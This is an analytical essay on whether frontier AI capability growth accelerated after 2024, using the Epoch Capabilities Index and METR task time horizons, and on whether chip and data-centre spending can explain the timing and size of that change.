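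There are too few benchmark results from before GPT-4 to show what a normal pace was. Few models from 2021 and 2022 have results on many of the benchmarks in the index, so Epoch AI lowered its usual minimum of four scores to three to include some of them. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, three times as wide as the one for GPT-5.5 Pro. The rate in the table is 17 or 7 points a year depending only on whether the comparison starts with Gopher or with GPT-3.5, which came out three months later.

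Epoch AI says its December conclusions hold without the early models. This is expected, because excluding those models removes the steep rise toward GPT-4 but keeps the flat year after it. The frontier therefore clearly rose faster after mid-2024 than in 2023, but it is unclear whether it also rose faster than in 2021 and 2022. If it did, it would be easier to argue that spending had a sustained effect.

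### Did the index leave its line in late 2026?

The ECI was still on its post-2024 line in September 2026. The line in Epoch AI's September update, which uses models released up to June, predicts a score between 165 and 166 for a record-setting model in September. By Lee's count, GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The frontier had been slightly below the line over the summer. At the end of August the line had passed 165, but the best model was still Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 162.5.

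Small differences from the line mean little, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds new results. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. By September 1, the scores were 161.6 and 162.5. At 14 points a year, the revision for Opus 5 equals more than two months of progress.

Two stronger models followed in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 shortly before its stock-market debut (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Zvi writes in *AI #195* that the two are tied at the top of the ECI.

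They share first place but are not above the trend. The trend line predicts a best score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from about 164.5 to 174. A model would need to beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in less than three months to score above that range. If the slope had doubled to 28 points a year at the start of September, the best score would have reached only about 171 by mid-November, which is still well inside the range. Even in simulations, Epoch AI needed two to three months of data to detect a twofold speed-up reliably. A second acceleration that began in the autumn of 2026 might therefore not be visible until early 2027.

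## Did the length of tasks that AI can complete start growing faster?

The length of the software tasks that frontier models can complete has probably grown faster since late 2024. Estimates of how much the growth rate increased range from 40% to more than 100%, depending on the starting year and the tasks chosen. By early 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, so METR's data are a poor guide to growth since then.

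### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take a person from one second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names takes three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a stock-trading simulation with custom GPU code takes eight hours.

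Skilled professionals were timed as they attempted most of the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. The researchers fit each model's results with the same kind of S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, but they take a task's difficulty from human working time instead of from models' scores:

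success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are estimated for each model. When t equals h, the success rate is 50% whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 should succeed in 77% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 23% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 24 minutes, or a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

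A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also for people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

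### Doubling times between three and seven months

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for models released from 2019 to early 2025, and found a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). A doubling time of d days gives a yearly growth factor of 2^(365/d), so the horizon grew about 3.4-fold a year, or 1.76 doublings.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set of tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The table compares growth on the old and new sets, with intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

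| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two estimates since 2019 agree partly because both fits use the same old horizons for models from before 2023, which METR did not run on the new tasks.

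Replacing tasks can change the measured growth rate even when the models stay the same. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, doubling every 159 days. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.6 to 214 minutes, doubling every 109 days. METR found that changing the testing software made little difference and attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

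Kwa and colleagues had already found that the measured growth rate depends heavily on the tasks used. For models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too short for its easier tasks, which would make early models' horizons too low and growth look too fast.

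### Finding the break

The 89-day doubling time alone does not show that growth sped up in 2024. It comes from one line fitted to models from 2024 onward, and showing a change requires comparing that line's slope with an earlier one measured on the same tasks. People also tend to choose the starting date after noticing that recent progress looks fast. In both columns of the table, each later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. A sudden speedup, gradual acceleration, or a slow year just before the starting date would each produce that pattern.

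The original paper contained some direct evidence of a change. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was so far above the trend line for all models since 2019 that a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Kwa and colleagues concluded that growth might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) dated most of the change later, estimating from the old tasks that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

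Epoch AI ran a breakpoint test without assuming a date and found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024. If the old doubling time was 196 days, growth that is 40% faster gives a doubling time of 140 days. This is close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023, whereas a doubling time of 89 days would mean growth 120% faster than the old trend. Whether the acceleration appears moderate or very large therefore depends mostly on which models are included in the fit.

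Comparing pairs of models shows when the growth rate changed. The table uses METR's new-task horizons for every model except GPT-2 and rounds doubling times to the nearest ten days.

| From | To | Change in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 220 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 3.5 to about 6 minutes | 550 days |
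| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | about 6 to 60 minutes | 90 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 60 to 320 minutes | 110 days |

The slow year after GPT-4 that flattens the ECI also appears here. The old tasks also give about 550 days for the second row, so the new tasks didn't cause the slowdown. Horizons then grew tenfold in nine months, and October 2024 falls in the middle of that period. Growth in 2025 was still about twice as fast as before GPT-4, so the change was more than a recovery from a slow year.

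The slow year affects how to read the eight-curve test described in the previous section. Epoch AI used horizon data from 2023 onward, so the earlier trend in that test comes largely from the period after GPT-4. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, but this doesn't mean that they outpaced the trend since 2019 by the same factor.

### How far errors in a horizon affect the trend

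In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, the shallow curves overstated the length of tasks they could complete 50% of the time. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less (METR, 2026).

A 20% cut would have little effect on the doubling time. The horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, and the cut would remove about a third of one doubling. The doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 to about 94 days, and the acceleration would remain.

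Other reasonable choices in the analysis matter more for individual models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of almost exactly 12 hours. METR found that other curve shapes could lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In one experiment, it counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

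A handful of tasks can have the same effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. A trend that started at Opus 4.5's horizon and doubled every 131 days would have reached six to eight hours by the release of Opus 4.6, depending on the size of the March correction. Including the public tasks therefore makes Opus 4.6 look well ahead of the trend instead of roughly on it.

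Estimates of how long tasks take humans are a further source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length was overestimated, which inflates the strongest models' time horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

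In a METR (2026) note on the trend's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors says he does not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still trusts the long-run trend because the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Errors are also correlated between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon.

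This defense works well for long periods but poorly for short ones. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times. For the doubling time over that period to be 196 days, Opus 4.5's horizon would have to be about 115 minutes, well below its interval of 170 to 729 minutes. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled only 2.4 times. If Opus 4.5's horizon was 170 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was still 60, the doubling time in 2025 was about 180 days, close to the old trend. The author concedes a similar point, which he credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

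### Running out of long tasks

METR can reliably estimate a model's 50% point only if it has enough tasks on which the model often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31. No task takes longer than 30 hours. If a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the set, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

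Intervals get wider as models approach that limit, especially at the upper end. With the old tasks, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its central estimate. The additional long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times, but in its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon above that limit shows that a model is very capable on these tasks, but can't show whether it is ahead of the trend. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would grow from 16 to 32 hours in a little over four months, and the tasks could barely distinguish the two.

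METR published longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated its assessment of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. A constant doubling time would fit that description, so it gives no evidence of a second acceleration. (The article also gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. The 2025 paper's figure was seven, and four is closer to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.)

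### Whether both measures share a flaw

The ECI and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but this evidence is weaker because both measures could be wrong for the same reason. One possible reason is that neither scale has a natural unit, meaning one that always represents the same increase. *General capability* gives the degree Celsius as an example of such a unit.

Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty for AI than going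 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same period that has the fastest growth in the table of model pairs. Some of the apparent speed-up around October 2024 must come from models passing through a range where small improvements produce large increases in the horizon. A breakpoint fitted to the logarithm of the horizon may reflect this crossing as much as any change in the pace of research.

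Fithian's result doesn't explain everything. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also in the flat stretch, so horizons should have grown easily between them, but they grew very slowly. This makes it more likely that progress really was slow that year. The last row of the table is also beyond the flat stretch, and its doubling time is still 110 days. The doubling time in the first row, which is mostly below two minutes, is 220 days. If a doubling means about the same amount of progress on both sides of the flat stretch, growth in 2025 was about twice as fast as before GPT-4. The main doubt is again whether Opus 4.5's horizon is accurate.

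To explain the apparent acceleration, a problem of units would also have to affect the ECI at about the same time. This is possible, but the ECI doesn't use human working times, so it has no obvious counterpart to the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Reasoning models have also lost the ECI record much sooner than GPT-4 did. Respacing the scale can't explain this, because it doesn't change how many days a model stayed in first place, but more frequent releases could, even without faster progress.

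The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage within one or two years. Its tasks also have to be scored automatically, and AI developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning. The time horizon therefore favors checkable problems, as the ECI does, and the acceleration in both may be real but apply to a narrower range of tasks than the charts suggest.

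Models do much worse on some work outside these tasks. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle are much shorter in real work than in benchmarks.

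The length of tasks that AI can complete can grow at the same rate even in areas where it is shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR's tracker describes the trends as similar exponentials at different levels. Kwa and colleagues also found that performance improved at similar rates on tidy tasks and on "messier" ones that give less clear feedback. However, these studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and similar growth over several years doesn't show that every area accelerated in late 2024.

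In Naam's data, the length of tasks that models completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether growth sped up, and they come too late to test what happened in 2024. But they suggest that task length can grow faster on benchmarks than in real work, a possibility that agreement between two benchmark-based measures can't rule out.

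## Do the timing and size of the spending match the 2024 acceleration?

Most of the spending came too late to cause the 2024 acceleration, and frontier developers' compute grew far too slowly to double the pace of progress by itself. AI chips bought in mid-2023 could have contributed to released models just in time, but the record-setting models of 2024 needed few of them. The spending more plausibly contributed indirectly, because it paid for experiments and reinforcement learning.

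### Both records on one timeline

Each month in the table is a date from the capability record minus the typical lag, which is ten months for chips and 23 months for a new site. Chips bought or sites begun after that month would usually have come too late to affect capabilities by the recorded date.

| Capability record | Date | Latest month for chips | Latest start of a new site | Four companies' capex when they bought the chips |
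|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI starts rising faster | April 2024 | June 2023 | May 2022 | Flat |
| First reasoning models | September 2024 | November 2023 | October 2022 | Flat |
| Time horizons start growing faster | October 2024 | December 2023 | November 2022 | About to rise |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | April 2024 | March 2023 | Rising fast, near the old trend |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | October 2024 | September 2023 | Rising fast, near the old trend |
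| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | August 2025 | July 2024 | Well above the old trend |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | January 2026 | December 2024 | Further above the old trend |

Subtracting the typical lag from either breakpoint gives a date in 2023, when total capex fell by about 1%. The four companies spent roughly $1.34 trillion between January 2023 and September 2026. At the typical lag, only the $154 billion spent in 2023, about 12% of the total, came early enough to affect a model released by October 2024. Using the shortest lag for chips, six months, moves the cutoff to April 2024 and raises the share to about a sixth.

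The timing fits even worse for new buildings. To contribute to a model in October 2024, a company would have had to start building a site by January of that year and work as fast as xAI did on Colossus.

The increase in capex growth seems to match in size, since going from 30% to 72% a year comes close to squaring the yearly growth factor. The timing doesn't fit very well. Total capex began growing faster around the first quarter of 2024, so the additional chips would typically have contributed to models from December 2024, and from August at the earliest. That is too late for the ECI's breakpoint in April. It could just about fit the time horizon's breakpoint in October, but by then developers would have had only a few months of purchases at the faster rate to add to the chips they already owned or rented.

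### The case for chips bought in 2023

Purchases of AI chips began rising sharply in the May–July 2023 quarter, before total capex did. The ECI's breakpoint falls ten months later, in the middle of March–May 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set new records for non-reasoning models between April and June 2024. On timing alone, this would be a good argument that the spending mattered.

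The match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the breakpoint's 90% interval spans 17 months, wide enough to include many other events. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, one chip delivers 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and a 90-day run would have needed between 3,000 and 16,000 H100s. That would have been a small part of what Nvidia was selling, since Colossus alone had more than 100,000 that September.

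The new chips could also have helped by allowing more developers to reach GPT-4's level. At the end of 2023, OpenAI was the only developer in Epoch AI's table with a model that scored at least as high as the original GPT-4. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had joined it by the end of September 2024, and Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek followed by the end of the year, bringing the total to nine. With more developers competing at the top, one of them is likely to break the record sooner.

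This could explain why the pause after GPT-4 ended. It is a less convincing explanation of why the slope stayed steep for two more years, since a field can only catch up once. Chips also can't fully explain the catching up. Alibaba and DeepSeek caught up despite US restrictions on the chips they could buy, and a year of published research and practical experience must have helped everyone.

### How much faster would compute have to grow?

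If compute were the only input, doubling the slope of AI progress would mean squaring compute's yearly growth factor, from fivefold to 25-fold. Over two years, a developer's compute would grow 625-fold instead of 25-fold.

The measured accelerations were smaller than a doubling. The 90% increase in the ECI's slope requires growth of 5^1.9, or about 21-fold a year, and the 40% increase for time horizons requires 5^1.4, or about 9.5-fold.

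Algorithms were improving as well, which one might expect to make things easier for compute. It does the opposite if they improve at a steady rate of their own. Write the slope as

annual rise in score = A + b × log10(G)

where A is the yearly gain from algorithms and b the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues put the total at about 0.55 units a year on their scale and A at about 0.30, which leaves 0.25 for compute. Doubling the total means reaching 1.10. Algorithms still supply 0.30, so compute has to supply 0.80, or 3.2 times as much as before, and G has to rise to 5^3.2, which is about 170. Compute would be doubling a total of which it had provided less than half.

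In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so both parts of the slope eventually scale with the growth rate of compute, and the requirement goes back to 25-fold a year. The table gives the yearly growth in compute that each assumption requires, from a starting rate of fivefold a year.

| How algorithms improve | Slope 40% steeper | Slope 90% steeper | Slope twice as steep |
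|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or in proportion to compute growth | 9.5-fold | 21-fold | 25-fold |
| At a steady 0.1 units a year | 11-fold | 29-fold | 36-fold |
| At a steady 0.3 units a year | 21-fold | 120-fold | 170-fold |

The upper end of Ho and colleagues' range for A is 0.5 units a year. If A is that high, compute contributes so little that no possible growth rate in compute would double the slope.

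Recorded compute growth is far below most of these figures. By Epoch AI's main estimate, OpenAI's total compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, enough to make the slope 15% steeper if progress depended only on compute. Anthropic's growth in 2024 is the fastest on record. Its spending on compute rose five- to sixfold, so its compute grew 6.5- to 8-fold if its chips delivered 30% more compute per dollar. That would make the slope 16% to 28% steeper than a baseline of fivefold growth would. Only the 9.5-fold growth required for time horizons is close to this, and Anthropic's spending growth slowed the following year.

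No frontier developer's compute is on record for the start of 2023, so compute growth that year, when Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled, could have been faster than any rate listed here.

The compute used to train each record-setting model is a more direct test. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Tripling over two and a half years is growth of about 1.55-fold a year, for which the formula gives a slope only 27% as steep as for fivefold growth. Based on compute for the final training run, progress should have slowed severely, but it sped up.

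Training compute for the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year, but these models were often not the best. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which exceeded the threefold limit without clearly beating competitors' best models.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI put many more chips into one training run for GPT-4.5, as would make sense if progress simply followed spending. Epoch AI estimates that training ran from about May to September 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. If installation took three months, the first of those chips arrived by about February 2024, a year before OpenAI released the model.

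An estimate based mainly on that site could be too low, because the site may not have had enough compute. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who says the company had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. He describes the aim as another tenfold jump.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI when it came out in February 2025. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.7 in December, and the 90% intervals don't overlap. o1 probably used much less training compute. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, with 1% to 30% more compute on top, which puts o1 at 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. At the same 40% efficiency, the low and high estimates for GPT-4.5's cluster and training time imply 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even with the highest value for o1 and the lowest for GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5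 would have used nearly twice as much compute.

Both models can be compared with GPT-4o, which scored 128.8 in May 2024. GPT-4.5 gained 8.8 points over it with roughly 12 times the compute, taking the middle of each range. o1 gained 13.9 points with at most 30% more. (It also thinks for longer before answering, so customers pay for part of the gain every time they use it.)

The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 allows a rough check on the size calculation. The gain was about 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, fivefold growth in compute a year gives about 6 points a year, the same as Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, whereas 14 points a year would need compute to grow about 50-fold a year. Two models are very little evidence for this rate. Better methods probably also account for some of GPT-4.5's gain, in which case compute would have to grow even faster.

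Six months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much as the previous generation, and continuing that pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the increased value of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers use reinforcement learning and similar methods. Until about September 2024, most language models got 100 times more pretraining than post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could use these techniques to cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that had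 needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining, with the same amount spent on post-training. The size of the saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data for estimating it.

Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 could have given OpenAI both benefits, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for experiments. Post-training a larger model requires more tests, and each test takes more compute because the model has to attempt many problems. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a Claude model from the previous autumn, and regarded this as a disaster. That Claude model scored 3 points lower than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, so the disappointment was about coding in particular.

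This case counts against the idea that larger training runs steepened the trend in 2024, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that spending in general did. OpenAI chose the smaller model partly because it was short of compute for experiments, and its R&D compute budget grew while the final training run shrank. Large models can also produce training data for smaller ones, so it is hard to say how much compute went into GPT-5.

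### The rise before reasoning models

Reasoning models don't fully explain the 2024 acceleration either, because the slow year after GPT-4 ended before they arrived. In Epoch AI's table, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by a little over 1 point a year up to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by about 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5. Because progress also sped up among models without reasoning training, other causes, including chips, may have contributed.

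The error bands are wide enough that there could conceivably have been no acceleration. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its 90% interval and GPT-4 Turbo's was at the top, the earlier rate was 7.5 points a year, and the later rate was between 7 and 12, depending on GPT-4.5's true score. Errors in opposite directions are unlikely because the models took many of the same tests, but the estimated rates of 1 and 11 points a year probably overstate the acceleration.

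It is also unclear how much of the rise came before reasoning models. Between GPT-4 Turbo in April and the release of o1-mini and o1-preview on September 12, 2024, the best non-reasoning score rose 2.4 points to 130.0, or 5.6 points a year, which is close to the long-run rate for non-reasoning models. Twelve days later, a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.7, which raises the rate to 11 points a year if the period is extended to that date. There are too few models to distinguish the rate before the first reasoning models from the rate around their release.

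The non-reasoning models of late 2024 may have been trained with some of the same methods as reasoning models. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, less than 2 points behind o1-preview and well within its margin of error. If developers were already giving such models much more reinforcement learning, that could explain both the acceleration among non-reasoning models and the arrival of reasoning models. Alternatively, the 2023 chips may have improved non-reasoning models first. The low compute of most record-setting models is evidence against that, at least for final training runs.

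### Reinforcement learning from a low base

The spending could have contributed to the acceleration by paying for the research behind reasoning models. Epoch AI noted in its review of 2025 that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The company needed many experiments to make reinforcement learning work at scale. The timing is plausible, since chips delivered in mid-2023 would have been running by that autumn, about a year before the first reasoning models.

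The size of this effect is much harder to judge. A larger budget lets researchers test more ideas in parallel, which might have brought the discovery forward by a year or by a week. There is no public account of how many experiments the discovery took. The slope formula doesn't help, because it describes the effect of giving a known method more compute.

Once the method existed, developers could scale it up with very little additional compute, because they had been using so little for it. Epoch AI cites one estimate of post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. The table applies that growth rate to a hypothetical model that starts with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of post-training compute.

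| Months | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute adds almost nothing to the total for the final run. The second nearly doubles that total, and the third multiplies it by more than five. If each increase brings a similar gain in capability, the trend steepens sharply without any unusual growth in total compute, which roughly matches the record for 2024 and 2025. A developer can't keep this up, because once post-training makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. For a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, the growth of post-training would drop from 1,000-fold a year to fourfold, and its contribution to the slope would fall by about 80%.

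On this view, the acceleration is temporary. Models keep the capability they gained, but progress returns to roughly its old pace unless researchers find another method that yields gains with little compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected post-training to keep growing rapidly for not much more than another year.

The real schedule must have been slower than the one in the table. On that schedule, starting from o1-preview, post-training compute would have caught up with pretraining compute by May 2025. Yet GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Either post-training compute grew more slowly than tenfold every four months, or it began at well under 1% of the total. Epoch AI mentions one likely limit on this growth, the time needed to build the environments in which models practice. Slower growth would extend the period when post-training used little compute,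 but it would also make that period a weaker explanation for the doubled slope.

Inference compute has a similar limit. Running a model ten times longer on each problem can raise its scores, but the extra time adds to the cost of answering every question, and chips used for inference aren't available for training.

### Did the slope rise again in 2025 and 2026?

Capital spending rose clearly above its old trend in 2025. With the typical lag, chips bought in the first quarter of 2025 would have contributed to models released between November 2025 and January 2026. If the extra spending sped up AI progress, a second acceleration should have begun in those months.

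The ECI shows no clear sign of a second acceleration. The best score in Epoch AI's table rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Starting instead from o1, which was a big step up from o1-mini, lowers the first rate to 11.5 points a year and makes the later rate about 30% faster. A modest acceleration is therefore possible, but the rate did not double again.

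The recorded growth in compute would also predict only a modest acceleration. If every frontier developer's compute growth had risen as OpenAI's did, from 3.7-fold to 4.5-fold, and compute were the only input, scores would rise by about 16 points a year instead of 14. That difference would be very hard to see, because Epoch AI revises the scores by 1 or 2 points whenever it adds results. The steady trend is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the 2025 spending, but weak evidence for or against a small one.

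Other signs of a second acceleration aren't clearly linked to spending. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's revenue grew 81-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter of 2026. He doubts this could last, partly because there isn't enough compute to serve the demand. But revenue can jump when a model crosses some threshold of usefulness, even if capability is rising at its usual pace. METR found faster progress at Anthropic after October 2025 but, according to The Indian Express, did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute.

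If reinforcement learning from a low base had been the only thing sustaining the faster progress, the pace should have begun to slow by late 2026, but two models in November were still near the trend line. One explanation is that the phase when reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little compute has lasted longer than expected. Another is that larger clusters sustained the pace as that phase ended. OpenAI's first chips at Abilene arrived in June 2025, and its models began to use that generation of hardware by December, which roughly fits the second explanation.

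Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. If that happened, spending has sustained the faster pace of progress since 2025, even though it did not cause the acceleration in 2024. This is hard to check because there is little public data on the training compute of models released since then.

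## Was more training compute behind the faster progress measured at Anthropic since October 2025?

More training compute was probably not behind the faster progress. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Spending may still have helped, because researchers also need chips to run experiments and the AI models that assist them.

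### What METR could see and publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and included about 15 interviews. METR's list of the data it received, quoted by Zvi, covered training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

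Anthropic also had the right to redact the public version. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark results against public data, but must take most of METR's explanation for the speed-up on trust.

### Twice as fast, or 1.4 times?

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges the overall pace to be around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

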